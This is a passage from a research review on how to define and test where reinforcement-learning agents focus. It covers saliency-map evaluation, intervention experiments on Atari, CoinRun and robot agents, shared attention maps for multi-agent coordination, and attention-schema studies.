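| Noise | Advantage of the action | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

When the insertion test uses black pixels, SARFA is best at finding what matters for the action, and flat patches are best for the value. When it uses noise, both do worse than a random map. SARFA had been using black to make its maps. When Huber and colleagues switched it to noise, its advantage score in the noise test rose from −0.74 to 1.12, but its score in the black test fell to about the level of the random map. A method's score therefore depends partly on whether it alters the picture in the same way as the test. A good score shows that the map predicts how the agent responds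 to one kind of damage, and researchers still have to decide whether that kind of damage is relevant to their question.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen) surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. All 46 treated the highlighted region as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence. In one of these cases, a Ms. Pac-Man agent seemed to have memorised positions, so researchers placed an extra pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent went past without eating it.

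Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers make claims an experiment could refute, specifying which objects are salient, what this implies the agent has learned to represent, and what behaviour that representation leads to. To test a claim, they change the game's state and have the game render the new image. This avoids blurs and grey squares, which the game would never produce. A researcher can still change more than intended. For example, moving the player to a new tile changes its distance from everything else.

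The study tested three claims, using A2C agents and editable copies of two Atari games. For each claim, it produced gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by hiding one object at a time.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels in the wall of bricks, based on a map that lit up around a tunnel. If that were true, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the area became fainter when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern, so the brightness depended on where the tunnel was. This undermines the evidence for aiming but doesn't show that the agent never aimed, because the experiment measured the maps and not where the agent sent the ball.

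The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent used the score as a guide to where it was on its usual route. The researchers changed the display in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
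- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

Over 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps, the changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score stayed about as salient as before. With the object-hiding maps, correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. In the text, all but one of these correlations are described as statistically insignificant, but the paper's figures show the reverse. The maps correctly identified something the agent depended on, but they couldn't show which changes to it would reduce the reward or what the agent was using it for.

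The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach. The blur maps from 1,000 frames of ordinary play partly supported this, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies directly, only one enemy still showed a significant effect, with a correlation of −0.13. Something else that varies during play probably produced most of the original pattern.

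Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. That seems right for a map on its own. The score experiment also suggests that researchers can reasonably use a map to choose what to alter in the game, then run the altered game to see what effect it has.

### Blinding an agent to one hazard

Researchers can also test an interpretation by editing the network. One team trained an agent without memory on randomly generated CoinRun levels, then used integrated gradients to attribute its value estimate to activity in a hidden layer. They grouped the results into features, including one that responded to buzzsaws and another that responded to enemies moving left.

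Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the layer's activity. To blind the agent to it, the team changed the next layer's weights so that they first multiplied the activity by

P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged, and the other term removes whatever lies along v. If the interpretation is right, the edited agent should start running into one hazard and go on avoiding the others. The team counted failures over 10,000 levels for each version:

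| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

This is strong evidence because the prediction was specific and could easily have failed. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right weakens it slightly, though enemies can change direction. The features came from the value estimate, but removing them changed what the agent did, so they affected the policy too.

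The last row shows that the edit did not completely blind the agent to buzzsaws. It raised buzzsaw failures about two fifths as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. A map of this feature alone would have understated how much the agent depended on buzzsaws.

The method also needs features that people can interpret. Two researchers judged 4% to 53% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and 70% to 96% in agents trained on 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, but they suggest this test works best on agents trained in varied environments.

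### Robots that find the object but reach elsewhere

Recent tests on robots show that attention weights don't always match behaviour. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models on simulated tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another. Five models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too.

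But π0.5's attention weights had followed the object. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the words "wine bottle" to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Someone who looked only at these weights would have predicted that the arm would go to the bottle.

The instruction can affect the arm by two routes in this model. Image patches can take in the object's name and pass on where the object is, or the part that produces movements can read the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn and counted reaches to the moved object, using a stricter criterion that excluded places where another task's object used to be:

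| Route blocked | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Directly from the instruction | 64 |

So the robot does use its sight of the object, but the direct route usually sends the arm back to the familiar place. Blocking that route more than doubled the successful reaches, although the movement part's attention to the object hardly changed. The map accurately showed what the network had located but poorly predicted what the arm would do. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) similarly reports that when an instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, the policies mostly picked up the original one, even though probes could recover the requested object from the networks' activity.

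Hiding an object and moving it can also suggest different things about how much an agent relies on seeing it. According to *VLA-Trace* (2026), painting over the target with background lowered π0.5's performance by an average of 76 points, which suggests that π0.5 depends heavily on seeing the target. Yet when the target is moved, the arm usually goes to the old place. Perhaps π0.5 needs to see something at the familiar place to complete the grasp but doesn't choose the place mainly by sight. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot still made the grasping motion after its target had been removed.

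### What each definition predicts in the corridor

In the corridor, each of the five definitions puts the agent's focus in a different place: its own tile, an empty floor tile, the score counter, the enemy and the key, or the door outside its window. Suppose the agent also receives its task in writing. The table shows how one change by a researcher should affect the focus at the same step, before the agent moves.

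| Definition | Remove the enemy | Mask the score | Turn the sensor to the enemy | Move the door | Change the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional attention | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Gaze | No change | No change | Moves to the enemy | No change | No change |
| Attention weights | May shift | May leave the counter | May shift | No change | May shift |
| Dependence of the action | Enemy drops out | No change, if the action ignored the score | Enemy may matter more | No change | Enemy or key may drop out |
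| Goal-directed attention | Still the door | Still the door | Still the door | Still the door | Moves to the new goal |

Masking the score counter is the best way to test whether an agent depends on the counter or only gives it a large attention weight. If the counter has the largest weight but masking it doesn't change the action probabilities, the agent isn't relying on what the counter displays. The researcher should mask the counter's pixels but keep its cell in the attention layer, because deleting the cell would rescale the other weights.

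Removing the enemy distinguishes dependence from position and gaze, but not from goal-directed attention. An agent that is trying to reach the door has a reason to watch an enemy beside the path, so the dependence and goal-directed definitions both predict that its action will change. To tell them apart, the researcher can repeat the removal during a task where the enemy is irrelevant, such as waiting in a safe place.

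Changing the task may alter the attention weights, the dependence and the goal together, so separating them takes a second change. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, combined changes in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. An agent in Crafter can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to collect one, and made versions with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. In 95.6% of the states, the value estimate was highest when both were present. Removing only the diamond would have shown that it mattered, but not that its importance depended on the pickaxe.

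Moving the door can't distinguish between competing explanations until the agent has information about the door's new position. The agent must either receive the whole board as input or walk far enough to see the change. Putting the door down a side passage also helps, because an agent that has only learned to go forward would walk past it.

None of the changes moves the agent, so none affects positional attention. If the researcher moves the agent and everything around it one tile along a uniform corridor, the positional focus becomes a different tile. But the observation is identical, so a policy without memory must give the same action probabilities. Position itself therefore can't guide this agent's actions.

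A result may also hold only for the plan the agent is following. In a catapult puzzle described in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), removing a deflector made a solution fail when the plan was to bounce a ball off it, but not when the plan was to launch the ball directly. If the corridor agent sometimes waits for the enemy and sometimes goes around it, a researcher should test both cases before saying what the agent attends to.

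### What remains hard

After any change, an agent may fail because the scene is unlike those it saw in training. The easier games of Blüml and colleagues solve only part of this problem. In their version of Freeway with all the cars standing still, crossing the road is trivial, but the scene may still be unfamiliar to an agent trained on moving cars. A useful control is to make an equally large change to something the agent supposedly ignores, as Beylier and colleagues did with the score display and a wall in Breakout.

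A removed object may also have no neutral replacement. Naderi and colleagues replaced diamonds with stone, which the agent can also mine, so they compared a diamond with something less valuable. Trying several replacements would show how much the result depends on the choice.

When cues are redundant, blocking one can fail to reveal that an agent depends on it. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route from the instruction in the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials, so the route looked unimportant. Its influence showed only when the object moved and the two routes favoured different places. Making cues disagree, as freezing the enemy's paddle does in Pong, is often more informative than erasing one of them.

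Some effects appear many steps later, which also complicates measuring how signals redirect an agent. To look for these effects, a researcher can save the game and continue it twice, once with the change and once without. Small random differences also accumulate, so the comparison needs many pairs of runs, including pairs with no change in either run to show how far runs drift apart anyway. Even then, a late difference may not reveal what the agent was attending to at the start, because removing an enemy, for example, could let the agent arrive sooner and meet something else.

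Memory is probably the hardest problem, since erasing the enemy from the current observation does not erase it from the agent's internal state. The CoinRun and Crafter agents had no memory, which made those tests much easier to interpret, and Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes to the game would not work well on agents with memory. A researcher could instead erase the enemy from all the agent's earlier observations, replay them to rebuild the internal state, and compare the next action. But the replayed history would still include the agent's detours around the erased enemy, and the agent may never have met such a history in training.

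## Can one agent use another's focus?

Suppose a second agent enters the corridor and can either deal with the enemy or go ahead to the door. Knowing that the first agent is watching the enemy would help it choose far more than knowing which tile the first agent is standing on. A practical test of each definition is therefore whether the focus it measures helps a partner work out what an agent is doing or about to do. If it does, the measurement has captured more than the agent's location.

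Position sometimes passes this test too, as with the agent that moved only when pursuing an apple. The Tartu agents responded to signals from the environment, not to each other's focus. Later experiments use the focus itself, usually as attention maps.

### A reward for matching maps

Lee and colleagues gave each agent an attention layer much like the one in the Atari agent of Mott and colleagues, and averaged the weights of its four heads into a single map of the board. At each step, all the agents receive an extra reward that depends on how similar their maps are:

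r = −Σⱼ Σₖ JS(Aʲ, Aᵏ)

Here Aʲ and Aᵏ are the maps of agents j and k, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The weight on r rises from 0 to 0.01 over the first 200,000 training steps because early maps are mostly noise.

Suppose one agent puts 0.8 of its attention weight on a stag and 0.2 on some berries, and the other agent does the reverse. The divergence between them is about 0.28 bits. The sum counts the pair twice, so with the penalty at its full weight, it comes to about 0.006 per step. That is small compared with the 5 points each agent gets for catching the stag, so an agent can still look elsewhere when it has a reason to.

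The researchers tested this reward in four Minigrid tasks, in which every agent receives the whole board:

- In Meetup, three agents must gather at the same landmark.
- In ColorGather, agents should all collect coins of the same colour.
- In StagHunt, a berry earns one point for the agent that takes it, while a stag earns five for both agents but requires one to stand beside it while the other catches it.
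- In TaskList, an agent must complete six steps in order, such as picking up a key and opening a door, and needs no help.

The matching reward made the clearest difference in StagHunt, where agents trained without it collected only berries. It also improved performance in Meetup. In ColorGather it did not change the final result, and agents mostly attended to the area around themselves with or without it. In TaskList, novices placed beside a trained expert learned faster if they earned the reward for matching attention.

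Agents with the attention layer but no matching reward outperformed MADDPG, a standard method in which a central network evaluates all the agents' actions together during training. The matching reward therefore accounts for only part of the improvement over older methods. Each result comes from five sets of agents.

Lee and colleagues call this attention goal-directed because the queries come from the policy's memory, which training shapes to increase future reward. But such queries could also reflect habit. Changing the goal while keeping the board the same would distinguish the two, but each of these environments had only one task.

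The agents also never received each other's maps. They could match their attention because they received the same board and trained together. The researchers suggest that matching helps because agents attending to the stag at the same time are more likely to try stag-related actions together, which makes the joint catch easier to discover. This helps during training and doesn't require either agent to interpret the other's focus.

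The reward also doesn't depend on whether the shared focus is useful. Two agents that put all their attention weight on the same blank wall have a divergence of zero, which is the best possible score.

### Partners from different training runs

In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself, and researchers often test it with that same partner. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, which matters because agents that train together can settle on arbitrary conventions that other agents haven't learned.

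Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents agree on one of the nine and always earn 1 point, but agents from another run may have agreed on a different lever. Two agents that have never played together and each pick at random from the nine earn an average of 0.11. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both identify.

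Their training method, other-play, finds that choice by giving the two players randomly relabelled versions of the same game. It maximises

J = average over φ of R(π₁, φ(π₂))

where R is the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game's rules unchanged. A convention such as "always pull the third lever" fails under this training because the third lever is different for each player.

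Conventions can also look like communication. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which introduces a cooperative cooking game, reports that self-play agents put an ingredient on the middle counter as a message. With partners they hadn't trained with, such agents sometimes stalled completely or kept delivering the wrong dish.

### Showing each agent its partner's map

Other-play removes arbitrary conventions, but some games have nothing like the 0.9 lever to replace them. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) designed such a game in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players have seven steps to deliberate, then each privately picks one of five cards. They score 1 if the cards match and 0 otherwise. During training, each player sees the cards in a different order and with different colours, so the players can't rely on a rule like "pick the left one" or "pick the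 red one". Random choices match 20% of the time.

MATE adds two things to other-play. The first is the partner's attention map from the previous step, which each agent receives as an extra layer of its image. Because the two agents' views are arranged differently, the program rearranges the map to fit the receiver's view.

Second, MATE trains attention at the level of objects. A detector marks the objects relevant to the task, and the program adds up each agent's weights over the cells of each object. It then trains these totals towards the objects the partner will attend to, with nearer steps counting more:

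L = −Σₑ q(e) · log p(e)

Here p(e) is the agent's share of attention on object e, and q(e) is the target share. Suppose the partner attends to card A now and first attends to card B two steps later. With a discount of 0.9 per step, A has a weight of 1 and B has a weight of 0.9², or 0.81. Dividing each weight by their total gives target shares of 0.55 and 0.45. The loss is smallest when the agent's shares equal the target shares.

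These are the results for the card game, averaged over 48 training runs:

| Training method | With the training partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Solved | Chance |
| Other-play | Chance | Chance |
| Matching reward of Lee and colleagues | Perfect | Chance |
| MATE | 0.872 | 0.823 |

The matching reward gave the same result for weights spanning three orders of magnitude. With MATE, the two agents' maps gradually converged on one card, which both agents then chose. The positional definition does not apply here, because the players have no location.

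Removing any of MATE's three parts reduced performance with strangers to chance. Without other-play, the agents returned to private conventions and scored perfectly only with their training partners. Without the partner's map, they did no better than agents trained with other-play alone. Without the object-level training, they still exchanged maps but failed to coordinate with strangers. Benintendi and colleagues conclude that a shared focus must be grounded in relevant objects before a new partner can interpret it.

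The last result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't rule out other explanations. The object-level loss both trains agents to follow their partner's focus and defines that focus in terms of objects, so removing it removes both. The loss also gives agents feedback at every step, whereas the game rewards them only at the end, so agents trained without it may have failed to discover a use for the maps. A cleaner test would keep other-play and the exchanged maps, and train agents to match their maps cell by cell without marking any objects.

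### Foraging and cooking

The second test was a foraging game on a 12 × 12 grid, in which two agents had 50 steps to collect eight apples and had to load each one together. Self-play agents scored 0.356 with their training partner and 0.229 with a stranger. MATE agents scored 0.460 with their training partner and 0.446 with a stranger. In the illustrated episodes, MATE agents converged on the same apple, while other-play agents each attended to their own surroundings and did not agree on a target in time.

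All these agents receive the whole board, so they can already use each other's positions. MATE's advantage over other-play is therefore some evidence that attention maps provide information that positions don't. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also removed the partner's map in this game, because the extra training on apples may have helped by itself.

The third test used a kitchen from OvercookedV2 in which only one agent can see the recipe. The other has to infer it, for example from the ingredient its partner is carrying. With unfamiliar partners, MATE scored 132.2, compared with 104.2 for self-play and 116.8 for other-play. Another method, which encourages agents to act more randomly during training, scored 125.3 at its best setting. MATE's lead over other-play and this method is uncertain, because their margins of error were 10.9 and 14.4, with 12 training runs per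 method. With their own partners, self-play agents scored 167.6 and MATE agents 143.3.

Sharing attention could help only part of the time in the kitchen, because the agents' views overlapped for about 262 of the 400 steps. During those steps, the shared area averaged 11 of the 50 cells in each view. Changing the observation seems to have helped more. Other-play scored 47 in the earlier OvercookedV2 experiments, which used a view with fixed coordinates. Benintendi and colleagues attribute most of their higher score of 116.8 to centring the view on the agent, which prevented conventions tied to particular places in the kitchen.

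MATE also needs someone to decide in advance which objects matter. This is easy when the objects are cards or apples, but a detector that marked the corridor's score counter as relevant would train agents to share a useless focus. The detector is needed only during training. The strangers in these tests were also fairly similar agents, trained by the same method and differing only in their random starting points. The researchers did not test MATE with people.

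An agent that works with people can't receive their attention maps directly. Long and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Attention Agents for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents to infer what others are attending to and adjust their own attention weights in response. In experiments with people, these agents cooperated better than the baseline agents. An earlier version, *Inverse Attention Agent in Multi-Agent System*, explains that the weights represent attention to different goals, so the inferred focus is closer to goal-directed attention than to a map of places.

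### Agents that model their own attention

An agent might also use others' focus better if it could track its own. Attention schema theory, from neuroscience, proposes that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, called an attention schema, and uses the same mechanisms to understand other people's attention.

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling visuospatial attention*, tested the first part of this idea with a single agent. The agent has to follow a falling ball through random black pixels and catch it with a paddle. It can move a window that clears away the random pixels inside it. It also controls a black square on a separate grid, which has no effect on the game but is part of the agent's input. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent would learn to use the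 square to record where its window was.

The agent did use the square to record the window's position, though imprecisely. When half the pixels were noise, it earned 3.74 of a possible 4 points for tracking and 1.73 of 2 for catching. When the researchers moved the square at random, its scores fell to 0.93 and −0.03. A separate network could locate the window 60% of the time from the noisy picture alone and 81% of the time when it also received the square. An agent whose square copied the window exactly did no better overall, so an imprecise record was enough.

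The square was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. If every pixel outside the window is black, for example, the window is obvious from the picture, so the agent doesn't need a record of it. The researchers trained only one agent at each noise level.

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, compared five ways of combining attention with a recurrent network in groups of agents. In the version closest to attention schema theory, the recurrent network learns to predict the output of the agent's attention layer and can switch off individual attention weights. This version performed best in a game about avoiding ghosts and another about cleaning a maze, but the researchers call the results preliminary and its advantages "marginal". The agents were rewarded as a group but did not have to judge each other's attention, so the improvement may have come from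 better control of their own attention.

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested whether one network could recognise another's attention patterns. They recorded the attention weights of one network, the sender, as it classified photographs. They then scrambled half of the records and trained a second network, the judge, to tell the real records from the scrambled ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

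| | Judge has a schema | Judge has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

The judge's own schema helped it somewhat, but the sender's schema mattered much more. Farrell and colleagues conclude that a network's attention is easier for others to interpret when the network learns to predict it. However, the schema also switches some weights off, and the researchers recorded the weights after this step, so records from senders with a schema contained exact zeros that the other records lacked. Those zeros may instead have made scrambling easier to detect. Testing senders that switch weights off without learning to predict them would separate the two explanations. The judge can also recognise a scrambled record without knowing which part of the photograph the sender was attending to.

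In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together. They earned more for colouring new pixels and less for choosing the same pixels on the same turn. Pairs where both networks had schemas earned an average of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network with a schema coloured few pixels, while its partner learned to colour more and more. The researchers think the schema made the first network easier to predict. But a network that colours less also leaves more pixels for its partner, and would be easier to avoid even if its choices were unpredictable.

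The evidence is thinner than Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026) suggest in their review, *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, when they write that attention schemas have "consistently resulted in improvements in cooperative tasks". One of the four studies they cite is the ball-tracking experiment, which had no second agent. In another study, *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained individual networks to classify digits, photographs and film reviews while predicting their own internal activity. The networks became simpler by two measures, but it was only a hypothesis that this would make them more predictable to others. Normandale and colleagues nevertheless credit the study with showing that networks with attention schemas become better at predicting others and more predictable to them.

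### A useful signal or a faithful map?

The card game shows that matching attention maps is not enough for coordination with strangers, but that a partner can use a map well when training has tied it to relevant objects. Such use is better evidence of shared focus than two similar maps, because the agents respond to each other. In Kaplan and Hafner's terms, it shows that an agent can detect and perhaps manipulate a partner's attention, but not that either agent understands the other's goal.

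A higher score in the other games is weaker evidence that agents use each other's maps, because agents may score higher just by acting better, as Lowe and colleagues point out. To check, a researcher could pause the foraging game, show an agent a false map with its partner's weight on a different apple, and see whether the agent's action probabilities change.

An agent's attention map might not explain its own decision, because MATE trains the agent's weights towards the objects its partner will attend to. The map therefore partly reflects a prediction about the partner. The loss also compares only how weight is shared among objects, so an agent could put most of its weight on the background and still satisfy the loss, as long as the rest fell on the right apples.

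A MATE map may therefore direct a partner to an apple without showing why the agent sharing the map acted as it did. To test whether the map is also faithful, a researcher would have to erase the highlighted apple from that agent's own observation. If the agent's action probabilities stayed the same, the apple in its current view was not driving its action, even if the map had helped its partner.
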